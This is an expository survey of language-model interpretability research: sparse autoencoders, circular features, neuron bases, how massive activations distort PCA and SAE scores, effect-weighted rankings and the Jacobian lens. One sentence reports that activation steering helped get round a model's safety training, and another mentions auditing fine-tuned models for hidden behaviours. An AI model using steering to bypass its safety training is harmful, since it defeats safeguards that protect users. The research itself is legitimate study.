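
### Sparse autoencoders

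A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, describe the standard design, which has two steps:

$$f=\sigma(W_{\rm enc}x+b_{\rm enc}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\rm dec}f+b_{\rm dec}.$$

The first step computes a list of strengths, called latents, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The second adds up the corresponding columns of $W_{\rm dec}$, each multiplied by its latent. Training reduces the squared error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$ while limiting how many latents are active, either with a penalty or with a rule that keeps only the largest. There are more latents than coordinates in the activation. For Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 coordinates, Sun and colleagues used 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

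In the three-feature example, the encoder can project onto each of the three directions. An activation along the first gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative numbers to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns the original activation exactly. PCA also minimises squared error, but it must use the same $k$ perpendicular directions for every input, while an SAE may use a different small set of directions for each.

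SAEs have their own problems. Barez and colleagues list latents that never activate, duplicate latents, and features that change with the random seed used in training. A few abnormally large activations can also distort the result. Not all features are rare, and some latents are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. These dense latents reflect signals in the model, although many researchers had suspected that they were a training artefact. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions that the dense latents span from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned hardly any dense latents. Some of the dense signals had recognisable roles, such as tracking the distance from the start of a sentence.

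Two of these dense latents together reconstructed most of the first principal component, one for each sign because latent strengths cannot be negative. The other dense latents mostly lay outside even the top five components. Sun and colleagues could explain less than half of the dense latents they found, so the SAE account does not fully explain dense signals either.

### Circles for days and months

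Some concepts do not fit on a line. If the days of the week lay in order along one direction, from Monday to Sunday, those two days would be at opposite ends even though they are neighbours. On a circle, each day is 51.4 degrees from the last, and adding two days is a turn of 102.9 degrees. The circle needs two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle, because Sunday and Tuesday have the same cosine (0.62) when the angle is measured from Monday.

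Engels and colleagues searched for such features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They excluded two-dimensional clouds that a rotation and shift could split into independent parts, like latitude and longitude, or into features that never occur together, like breeds of dog. An SAE tends to cover a circle with many similar directions, so they grouped SAE directions by cosine similarity and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. The circle was usually clearest in PC2 and PC3, because PC1 measured how strongly the feature was present.

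They then tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. Engels and colleagues took the first five principal components of the activations at the token naming the starting day or month, and fitted a plane in which the days or months lay on a circle. They moved the activation to another day's point in that plane and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

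The result is strong evidence that the models use the circles for these tasks. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so a model can have them without being able to do the arithmetic. It is unclear how common such features are. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups on a score for irreducibility, and most of the other high-scoring groups had no obvious meaning.

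### Separate subspaces for separate factors

A network may also keep different kinds of information in separate small subspaces. *Transformers learn factored representations* tests this on artificial data in which every token encodes the outputs of five hidden random processes. The transformer's input is only the token's number, from 0 to 431, which doesn't reveal that there are five processes. To predict the next token, it has to estimate the state of each process, which takes two numbers. Tracking all five jointly takes $3^5-1=242$ dimensions, while tracking them separately takes $5\times2=10$.

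In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. Each process had its own plane, nearly perpendicular to the others. The main network had only 120 coordinates, too few for the joint representation, but the tendency towards separate planes also held in a network with 480. Within a plane, contexts that lead to similar predictions lie close together, so overlap there has a use, whereas in superposition it is only a drawback.

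This result partly supports the view that a few dimensions suffice, because when processes are tracked separately, their dimensions add up instead of multiplying. But a thousand independent processes of this kind would still need 2,000 dimensions. PCA can show how many dimensions there are without identifying the processes, since two processes with similar variance can share a component. To find each plane, the researchers had to vary one process while holding the other four fixed, which requires knowing what the processes are.

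They also replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes separate tracking lose information. The networks still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With more noise, the networks later expanded into more dimensions and predicted better, so a count of dimensions early in training would have been too low.

Effective dimension also changes during the training of real language models. In 2025, Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured it in saved copies of the OLMo and Pythia models, using the last layer's activations at the end of 15,000 text sequences. Their measure is

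$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of variance along component $i$. For shares of 90% and 10% it is 1.4, and for two equal shares it is 2. It fell rapidly at the start of training, then grew two- to threefold, then fell again, although the models' prediction error decreased almost throughout.

The Pythia models' predictions matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training data most closely near the end of the expansion. Most of the improvement on a test of factual questions came during the later contraction. This suggests that performance can improve while variance becomes concentrated in fewer directions, but it does not show that the directions with less variance had stopped mattering. In later training, fine-tuning on example answers spread the variance over more directions, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers concentrated it in fewer.

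### Regions with their own directions

All the methods so far use the same directions everywhere in activation space. But the directions that distinguish kinds of film may be useless for distinguishing uses of the word "National". Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, therefore divide the space into regions, each with its own centre and its own few directions. The model, a mixture of factor analysers, is

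$$x=\mu_k+W_kz+\epsilon,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$, the columns of $W_k$ are its directions, $z$ gives the position along them, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Training adjusts the centres and directions to make the observed activations as probable as possible. An activation then belongs mostly to the region that explains it best.

Shafran and colleagues trained such mixtures on 100 million activations from each of several layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with up to 32,000 regions and ten directions per region. A mixture with 8,000 regions has about 88,000 vectors, but it can describe most of an activation with one centre and ten numbers. In one region around the token "National", moving an activation towards the centre promotes words like "Association" and "Museum". One of the region's directions separates sports leagues from the rest, and another separates committees and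 congresses.

Broader concepts often cover several regions. Of the 670 regions examined, 61% had at least one region with the same theme among their three nearest. The emotions, for example, occupy a group of neighbouring regions, some specific to happiness or surprise. A single valence axis might still run through such a group, but it would describe only how the regions are arranged, not the differences within each one.

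The mixture's parts were also easier to interpret than SAE latents. Weighted by size, 96% of them made sense in context, compared with 29% for the SAEs. The two figures are not fully comparable, because human annotators judged whether a position within a region placed the activation among similar examples, whereas a language model judged whether existing descriptions of the SAE latents fitted the text.

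### Principal components on a benchmark

Shafran and colleagues also compared the methods on a benchmark for locating specific information in a model. The RAVEL tasks concern facts about an entity, such as its continent, and the multiple-choice task (MCQA) concerns the position of the correct answer. The benchmark selects some of a method's directions, changes the activation along them, and scores whether the model's answers change as they should. In the table, "regions" means the mixture of factor analysers. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a supervised method that learns its own directions from labelled examples.

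| Model | Task | PCA | SAE | Regions | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
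| Llama 3.1 8B | MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

PCA beats the SAEs in four of the eight settings, with a clear lead on multiple choice and a negligible one on language in Llama. It also beats the regions on multiple choice in Llama. These results suggest that SAEs are not a straightforward improvement on PCA. They do not show that explained variance is a good guide to which components are useful, because the benchmark uses labels to choose among the components, and the useful ones need not be those that explain the most variance.

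The regions outperform PCA in every RAVEL comparison, by between 7 and nearly 16 points. Using only the regions' centres hardly changes Gemma's scores on these tasks, so most of the relevant information is in which region an activation belongs to. On multiple choice, the same restriction cuts Gemma's score from 80% to 39%, so the position within a region matters too. PCA does well on this task.

Shafran and colleagues tested steering with the procedure of AxBench, a benchmark that scores how strongly the steered text expresses a concept and how fluent it remains. Moving activations towards a region's centre roughly doubled the median score of SAE steering in Gemma and improved it by about a third in Llama, except at one of Llama's two layers. It also beat difference-in-means directions in most settings. Prompting the model and a supervised steering method called ReFT-r1 both did better than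 any of these. Shafran and colleagues did not include PCA in the steering test, so Im and Li's earlier comparison, in which the difference in means beat PCA at steering refusal, is more relevant to PCA's value for steering.

### Individual neurons

Some researchers now doubt that we need to learn new directions. The neurons in a transformer's feed-forward blocks are already meaningful axes, which the residual stream lacks. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, or about 459,000 such vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so using neurons also gives a very long list of directions.

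Researchers had largely abandoned neurons as units of analysis because many respond to unrelated inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the token "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented something related to the fact.

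Neurons can also give a compact description of a single task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neuron descriptions are as sparse as those from SAEs, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

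Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks, called experts. When they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts on each token and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one far more important than any other.

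Their colleague Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons that first made the idea popular. The best-known example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes such neurons mainly to flaws in the network's architecture and to weak tools. With ordinary architectural improvements and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. If that is right, superposition matters less in neurons than many researchers thought, but a model can still have far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions.

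Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. This counts against the hope that a fixed, short list of neurons will keep working as models grow.

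### Components of the parameters

Another option is to divide up the weights. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c\,v_c^\top.$$

Each subcomponent responds to the part of the activation along $v_c$ and writes its result along $u_c$. The singular value decomposition also produces a sum of this form, but its pieces must be perpendicular and cannot outnumber the matrix's rows or columns. Braun and colleagues drop both restrictions, which allows features in superposition.

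A second network learns which subcomponents each token needs. The training procedure then removes the others fully or partly, in many combinations, and penalises any change in the model's output. Some combinations are random, and an optimiser picks others to change the output as much as possible. This is stricter than removing all the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents at once, because two of them might cancel each other, and the output would then change only if one was removed without the other.

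Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, and an average of 205 of them (2.1%) were needed for each token. Many had clear roles, such as responding to coordinating conjunctions. Doubling or quadrupling the number of subcomponents available did not increase the number used, whereas SAEs and similar tools usually split broad features into narrower ones when more features are available.

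The figure of 205 is probably too low for a faithful description of the model. Running only the subcomponents marked as necessary raised the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold. The original model reached that loss after only 8% to 12% of its training compute. The decomposition also failed when the optimiser had more steps to find damaging combinations. The KL divergence from the original predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 40 after 320. Even this tiny model needed thousands of subcomponents overall.

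### Few directions for each behaviour

Defenders of the low-dimensional view can accept most of these findings and still argue that a single behaviour may depend on few directions even when the whole network uses many. If 1,000 behaviours each depend on four directions, with none shared, they fill 4,000 dimensions, but someone studying one behaviour still needs only four. Examples include the plane that Engels and colleagues found for weekday arithmetic and the small set of neurons that controls verb agreement. The persona components are a similar case for character.

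PCA can find such directions if the behaviour in question is the main thing that varies across the inputs. On the weekday and month prompts, the circle appeared in the first two components at many layers. On ordinary text, where few sentences require calendar arithmetic, the same plane would account for very little of the variance.

The reply is convincing for behaviours that someone has already identified and can vary on purpose. But accepting it means giving up the stronger claim that one short list is enough for the whole model. A longer list is also more useful for finding behaviours that nobody has thought to test. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions, and the comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden.

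## Whether the directions of largest variance matter most

PCA ranks directions by how much activations vary along them, without reference to the model's output. Using it to argue that a model is low-dimensional therefore assumes that the directions of largest variance matter most. This is plausible because later layers can pick out a large signal more easily than a small one, but in many language models the largest signal carries almost no information about the text.

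### Thirty components in six models

*Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems* (Lee and Vijayan, 2026) provides typical evidence for low dimension. Lee and Vijayan gave six open models, with 6 to 32 billion parameters, short prompts that each contained five worked examples of a task followed by a question. The tasks included giving a word's antonym and naming a country's capital. They recorded the residual stream at every token and layer and ran PCA. Thirty components, in spaces of roughly 5,000 dimensions, held between 40% and 90% of the variance.

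This is weaker evidence than it looks. Every prompt had the same layout, with "Q:" before each question and "A:" before each answer, so some of the leading components may mostly describe the layout. Lee and Vijayan also point out that a component can account for a lot of variance without the model using it.

Lee and Vijayan therefore ranked the thirty components by how well the positions of the question word and the separator predicted the answer word's position along each component. Then they pushed the activation of the last separator by equal amounts along either the three best-fitting components or the three worst-fitting ones. In three of the four models tested, the best-fitting components changed the answer at least 96% of the time, and the worst-fitting ones at most 25% of the time. In the fourth, Gemma 3 27B, the best-fitting components changed between 9% and 72% of answers, depending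 on the task. All of these components were among the thirty with the largest variance, so variance alone did not identify the ones that mattered. Lee and Vijayan did not push along any of the thousands of directions outside the thirty, so the experiment doesn't show whether those directions matter.

They had also scaled every activation to length 1 before running PCA. Without that step, a few tokens could have determined the whole result.

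### Massive activations

In many transformers, a few activation values at certain coordinates and tokens are far larger than all the others. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, review earlier work that traced these massive activations to the early feed-forward layers, and sometimes to individual weights. The values are often nearly the same from one text to another.

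Massive activations seem to help with attention. An attention head collects information from earlier tokens, and the weights it gives those tokens must add up to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to collect. In that case, the weight tends to go to a token with a massive activation, often the first in the text. Such a token is called an attention sink.

These values occur at particular coordinates, even though rotating the residual stream leaves the model's function unchanged. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023) tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate and so would have trained a rotated model differently.

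A few huge values can dominate PCA, because a signal's contribution to the variance grows with the square of its strength. Suppose a massive activation of 1,000 occurs on 1% of tokens, and everything else has a combined variance of 500. The massive activation contributes a variance of 9,900, or 95% of the total. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan examined, PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

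PC1's share was measured at every layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and compared with its share in three untrained copies with random weights. The table shows some of the layers, numbered from 0.

| Where in the model | PC1's share, trained | PC1's share, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layer 3 | 92.7% | 3.8–4.9% |
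| Layer 6 | 92.4% | 3.8–4.4% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 4.0–4.5% |
| After the final normalisation | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

The untrained copies processed the same text, so neither the text nor the architecture is enough to produce a dominant PC1. Training produces it, mostly within the first four layers. Someone who looked only at layer 6 might call this model practically one-dimensional, but the output of the final normalisation has no such dominant direction.

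Leaving out the first token sometimes solves the problem. It lowers PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. But in Qwen 2.5 7B, massive activations also occur at later positions, and PC1 still accounts for 99.7% of the variance.

### How a good score can hide a large error

Suppose some method reconstructs the activations approximately, and we score it by the share of variance it fails to explain. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared error is the sum of a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 the content. If PC1's share of the total variance is $w$, the unexplained shares are related by

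$$U_{\rm total}=w\,U_{\rm PC1}+(1-w)\,U_{\rm content}.$$

PC1 is a single strong signal, which an SAE reproduces almost perfectly. Setting $U_{\rm PC1}$ to zero gives

$$U_{\rm content}\approx\frac{U_{\rm total}}{1-w}.$$

If $w$ is 0.99, the reported error is a hundred times smaller than the error measured on the content alone. A method that reproduced only PC1 would appear to explain 99% of the variance.

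Delisle and Tan measured both errors for SAEs that they trained on several models, and the formula was accurate to within 0.2%.

| Model | PC1's share | Total variance missed | Content missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 892 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

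The Qwen SAE explains 99.96% of the variance, which is the usual score for an SAE, but it misses a third of the content. The first principal component alone explains 99.89%, so the SAE's 14,336 features improve the score by less than a tenth of a percentage point over a single number per token. Qwen's SAE has the best score in the table and Gemma's the worst, but Qwen's is the worst at reconstructing content.

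With PC1 removed, the activations no longer look very low-dimensional. On Wikipedia text, the next 64 principal components explained between 25% and 66% of the content, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, they explained 31%, while an SAE with 64 active features per token explained 75%.

### Unstable features in sparse autoencoders

PC1 also interferes with judging which SAE features are important. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the same activations with several random seeds, and measured a feature's importance by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they set that feature to zero. In five of the models, the top 50 features recurred less often than random ones, though one would expect the most important features to turn up in every run. Of those 50, 43 to 48 had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

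The reason is that an SAE can build PC1 in infinitely many ways. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, and take two features at 60 degrees to $v$:

$$d_+=\tfrac12v+\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}u,\qquad d_-=\tfrac12v-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}u.$$

The directions $d_+$ and $d_-$ sum to $v$, so an activation of $100v$ equals $100d_++100d_-$. Replacing $u$ with another perpendicular direction gives a different pair that works equally well. The most common kind of SAE in these experiments limits how many features are active but not how strongly they activate, so nothing in its training favours one pair over another.

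Removing $d_-$ leaves $50v+86.6u$, which has a large component along $u$, where the original activation had none. The model's predictions get worse, so the feature looks vital, although $u$ was an arbitrary choice. Delisle and Tan checked this in four models by removing only the part of each top feature that lay outside PC1. That alone caused 88% to 100% of the damage.

The correction is to subtract the PC1 part of each activation, train the SAE on the rest, and add the PC1 part back before passing the result to the model. In the affected models, between 4% and 39.5% of the top-50 features had a match in another run before the correction, and between 73% and 99.5% did afterwards. The content error fell by 34% in Qwen and by up to 5% in the others. Qwen gained so much partly because a standard SAE wastes capacity there, with about 63 of the 64 active features helping to build PC1 on tokens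 with massive activations. For an existing SAE, excluding features that partly align with PC1 from the importance ranking works about as well and requires no retraining.

The correction doesn't make SAEs stable in general, since only 44% to 68% of features across whole dictionaries recur between runs, with or without it. Not all published SAEs have the problem. The Llama Scope collection and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, for example, have total and content errors within a few per cent of each other, largely because of how their developers normalised the activations.

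### Whether the model needs PC1

PC1 does matter. In one test, Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's position along PC1 with the average over all tokens. In another, they used the average over tokens at the same place in the text. They also ran the first test on PC2. The table gives the prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Model | Unedited | PC1 at overall average | PC1 at average for its position | PC2 at overall average |
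|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.67 |

Removing the variation along PC1 ruins Qwen's performance and badly damages Llama's. But Llama, GPT-2 and Gemma perform as well as before if PC1 is held at its usual value for each position, regardless of the text. These three models depend on the signal being present, but hardly at all on whether it changes with the words. Qwen is different, probably because its massive activations are not confined to fixed positions.

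Delisle and Tan found a similar result when they trained classifiers on the activations to recognise sentiment, topic and emotion. Average accuracy with the full activations was between 79% and 86%, depending on the model, and removing PC1 changed it by less than 0.2 percentage points. Classifiers that used PC1 alone reached only 38% to 40%, compared with about 35% for guessing.

A direction can be necessary for the model to work at all and still carry almost no information about the input text. Explained variance doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of importance, and it doesn't reliably predict how much removing a direction will harm the model. For instance, removing the variation along the second principal component hurt GPT-2 and Llama, but made no difference to Qwen and slightly improved Gemma.

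### Variance multiplied by effect

A better ranking would also account for how strongly the output responds to each direction. Suppose activations vary along two perpendicular directions, with variances of 100 and 1. The squared change in some output from a step of length 1 is 0.001 along the first direction and 10 along the second. The expected squared change in the output is the variance multiplied by this squared effect, which gives 0.1 for the first direction and 10 for the second.

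| Direction | Variance | Share of variance | Squared effect per unit | Product | Share of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 99% | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Second | 1 | 1% | 10 | 10 | 99% |

PCA keeps the first direction and discards nearly everything that affects the output. (Something similar may happen with gradients during training, where the largest directions need not do most of the learning.)

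For a whole model, let $S$ be the covariance matrix of the activations and $H$ the Fisher information matrix of the predictions with respect to the activations. If we replaced every activation with the average one, the predictions would change by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of roughly $\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(HS)$ on average. The eigenvalues of

$$S^{1/2}HS^{1/2}$$

add up to $\operatorname{tr}(HS)$, so they divide the total effect among directions in the way that PCA's eigenvalues divide the total variance. Finding the eigenvectors amounts to whitening the activations and then ranking directions by how much the output responds.

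This also removes PCA's dependence on units. Multiplying a variable by 10 multiplies its variance by 100 and divides its squared effect per unit by 100, so their product stays the same.

The method can fail on massive activations, though, because derivatives describe only small changes. Take an activation of $(1000,\,1)$, which the next layer divides by its length to get about $(1,\,0.001)$. Raising the first number to 1,100 barely changes the result, so the derivative is close to zero and the first direction appears irrelevant. But setting that number to zero changes the result completely, to $(0,\,1)$. A ranking based on derivatives at a single point could therefore discard the signal that Qwen depends on. Anyone who uses such a ranking should check it by removing directions.

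### Methods that start from the output

An early version of this idea, the Local Interaction Basis of 2024, discarded directions that did not affect later layers and aligned the remaining axes with the derivatives from one layer to the next. It improved on PCA in small networks trained on modular addition and image classification, but gave no substantial benefit in language models.

Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, work with the parameters instead of the activations. Averaging a Fisher matrix over many inputs makes a parameter direction that matters for one input in a thousand look a thousand times less important than it is for that input. They avoid this by computing a separate matrix $F_i$ for each example and approximating all of them with a shared list of directions $h_j$:

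$$F_i\approx\sum_j W_{ij}\,h_jh_j^\top,\qquad W_{ij}\ge0.$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ measures how much direction $j$ matters for example $i$, so one prediction can depend on several directions. A full matrix for a model with billions of parameters would have quintillions of entries, so Matena and Raffel use random projections to make the calculation feasible. They also scale every matrix to the same magnitude, because otherwise a few unusual examples would dominate the result, much as massive activations dominate PCA.

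Matena and Raffel applied the method to a language model with 360 million parameters and found that many of the directions corresponded to recognisable strategies for the task. Changing the parameters along one of these directions selectively disrupted that strategy. They chose in advance to list 512 or 2,048 directions for each task, so these numbers are not estimates of how many directions the model needs.

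The most striking result comes from Anthropic. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which finds directions in the activations by their average effect on the words a model will produce. For each layer $\ell$ they compute

$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{{\rm final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

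the average derivative of the last layer's activation at token $t'$ with respect to layer $\ell$'s activation at token $t$. The average covers a thousand prompts and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final activations into scores for tokens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Activation along the "soccer" direction makes the model more likely to say "soccer", now or later.

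Gurnee and colleagues approximate each activation with a combination of at most about 25 of these lens directions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, that combination never accounts for more than 10% of the variance. To test how much it affects the model's answers, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's internal representation of each concept into the part that the lens directions capture, which held a median of 6% to 7% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping one concept for another along the lens part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for a swap of equal size along the remainder.

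Equal-sized swaps test the effect per unit of length, but the remainder is naturally almost four times as long as the small part, so its length could make up for a weaker effect. But in a related experiment, where the model was supposed to report any thought the researchers had inserted, pushes along the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength. When Gurnee and colleagues prevented the concept from re-entering the lens directions at later layers, the remainder's effect on the swaps fell to zero.

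This is strong evidence that a small share of the variance can control what a model reports, though it is less surprising because the lens selects directions by their effect on words. The remaining 90% or more of the variance is also useful. With the lens directions suppressed, the model could still parse its input and write fluently, but it had trouble with complex reasoning. Although only a small number of lens directions are active at a time, there are more of them in total than dimensions, so they don't support the view that a few directions are enough for the whole model.

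The lens may also work less well in small models. In *J Lens a Failed Replication on GPT 2*, it did worse than the simpler logit lens, which omits $J_\ell$, at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These results count against the claim that averaged derivatives improve on the logit lens everywhere, but the paper doesn't test the swaps in Claude.

### Where concepts lie

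Large variance can be a poor guide to meaning. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) found that directions for concepts lay mostly outside the leading axes in most of 17 models. They used 27 concepts defined by pairs of words, such as male and female forms or a verb's present and past tense, and took the mean difference in activations for each. They then added axes in order from largest variance to smallest. The axes had to cover 93% of the variance before they accounted for half of a typical concept vector's squared length, compared with 76% for a random direction.

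The result concerns the variance of the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token the model can output, so it doesn't show that PCA of activations would miss the concepts. The result also varies between models. Two of the Llama models were close to the random figure, and one mixture-of-experts model was below it. Taking the difference between paired words could produce such a pattern by cancelling whatever the words share, but Acharya and colleagues saw the same tendency in SAE features and in classifiers, which don't rely on subtraction.

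In the steering tests on two Llama models and one Gemma model, pushing along the high-variance part of a concept vector disrupted the text more than pushing along the low-variance part. In Gemma 2 2B, for instance, perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text) rose by 4.8% for the high-variance part and 1.8% for the low-variance part. Qwen 2.5 3B and Mistral 7B did not show this difference. The high-variance axes also carried slightly more information about parts of speech in six of eight models. They may therefore matter more for grammar than for the concepts tested here.

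Across 18 models, the leading principal components of the activations are on average 84 to 87 degrees from the direction that the unembedding matrix assigns to the token the model is about to predict. This alignment is weak, but stronger than chance would produce. An angle of 85 degrees has a cosine of 0.09, compared with about 0.016 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, which are also almost perpendicular. The large angles therefore don't prove that the largest variance has nothing to do with the prediction. Later layers can also turn a component towards the prediction, which comparing angles at one layer would miss.

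Some evidence suggests that large activations matter. Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, selected individual coordinates by the size of their activations and found that they responded to recognisable things such as quantities, symbols or technical terms. Steering only those coordinates worked better than steering every coordinate, both for adapting a model to a field and for getting round its safety training. This is compatible with PC1 carrying little content. PCA on a general collection of text may rank a coordinate that is always huge at the first token above one that becomes large only in mathematical text, even though only the second is informative.

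### A test that would decide

To compare the two rankings directly, researchers could use the same texts to choose $k$ directions by variance and another $k$ by variance multiplied by effect. On new texts, they would keep each activation's component along the chosen directions and replace the rest with its average at that position in the text. They would then measure how much the predictions changed, for many values of $k$. Both sets should include PC1 in models like Qwen, so that neither ranking does better merely because it preserves the attention sinks.

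If the two rankings needed similar numbers of directions to preserve the predictions, variance would be a good enough guide, and PCA would be the better choice because it is simpler. If the variance ranking needed 500 directions and the other needed 50, a PCA spectrum would be a poor guide to how many directions matter. If both needed thousands, neither ranking would support the claim that a few directions are enough. The test would also have to score uncommon abilities, such as calendar arithmetic, separately, because losing them would barely change an average over ordinary text.

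The success of SliceGPT suggests that using PCA to discard the directions of lowest variance is fairly safe. The results for PC1 and PC2 give much less reason to trust how PCA ranks the directions of highest variance, which most low-dimensional pictures of a model are based on.

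## How many directions learning needs

During training, too, a direction can be large without being useful. Networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, an algorithm computes the gradient of the training loss, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. In many networks, nearly all of the gradient lies in a handful of directions, but learning stopped when researchers confined training to those directions.

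### The dominant and bulk subspaces

The directions in question come from the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss $L$. If $g$ is the gradient and the weights $\theta$ change by a small step $\delta$, then

$$L(\theta+\delta)\approx L(\theta)+g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

Eigenvectors of $H$ with large eigenvalues are sharp directions, along which the loss curves steeply, and those with small eigenvalues are flat directions. They roughly correspond to the stiff and sloppy directions of a Fisher matrix, but the eigenvalues of $H$ are not evenly spaced. For a network that sorts inputs into $k$ classes, $H$ usually has about $k$ large eigenvalues, and nearly all the others are close to zero. For large language models, *BSFA* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a few tens of prominent eigenvalues.

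The top $k$ eigenvectors span the dominant subspace, and everything perpendicular to it is the bulk subspace. In a network with ten classes and a million weights, the dominant subspace has 10 dimensions and the bulk has 999,990.

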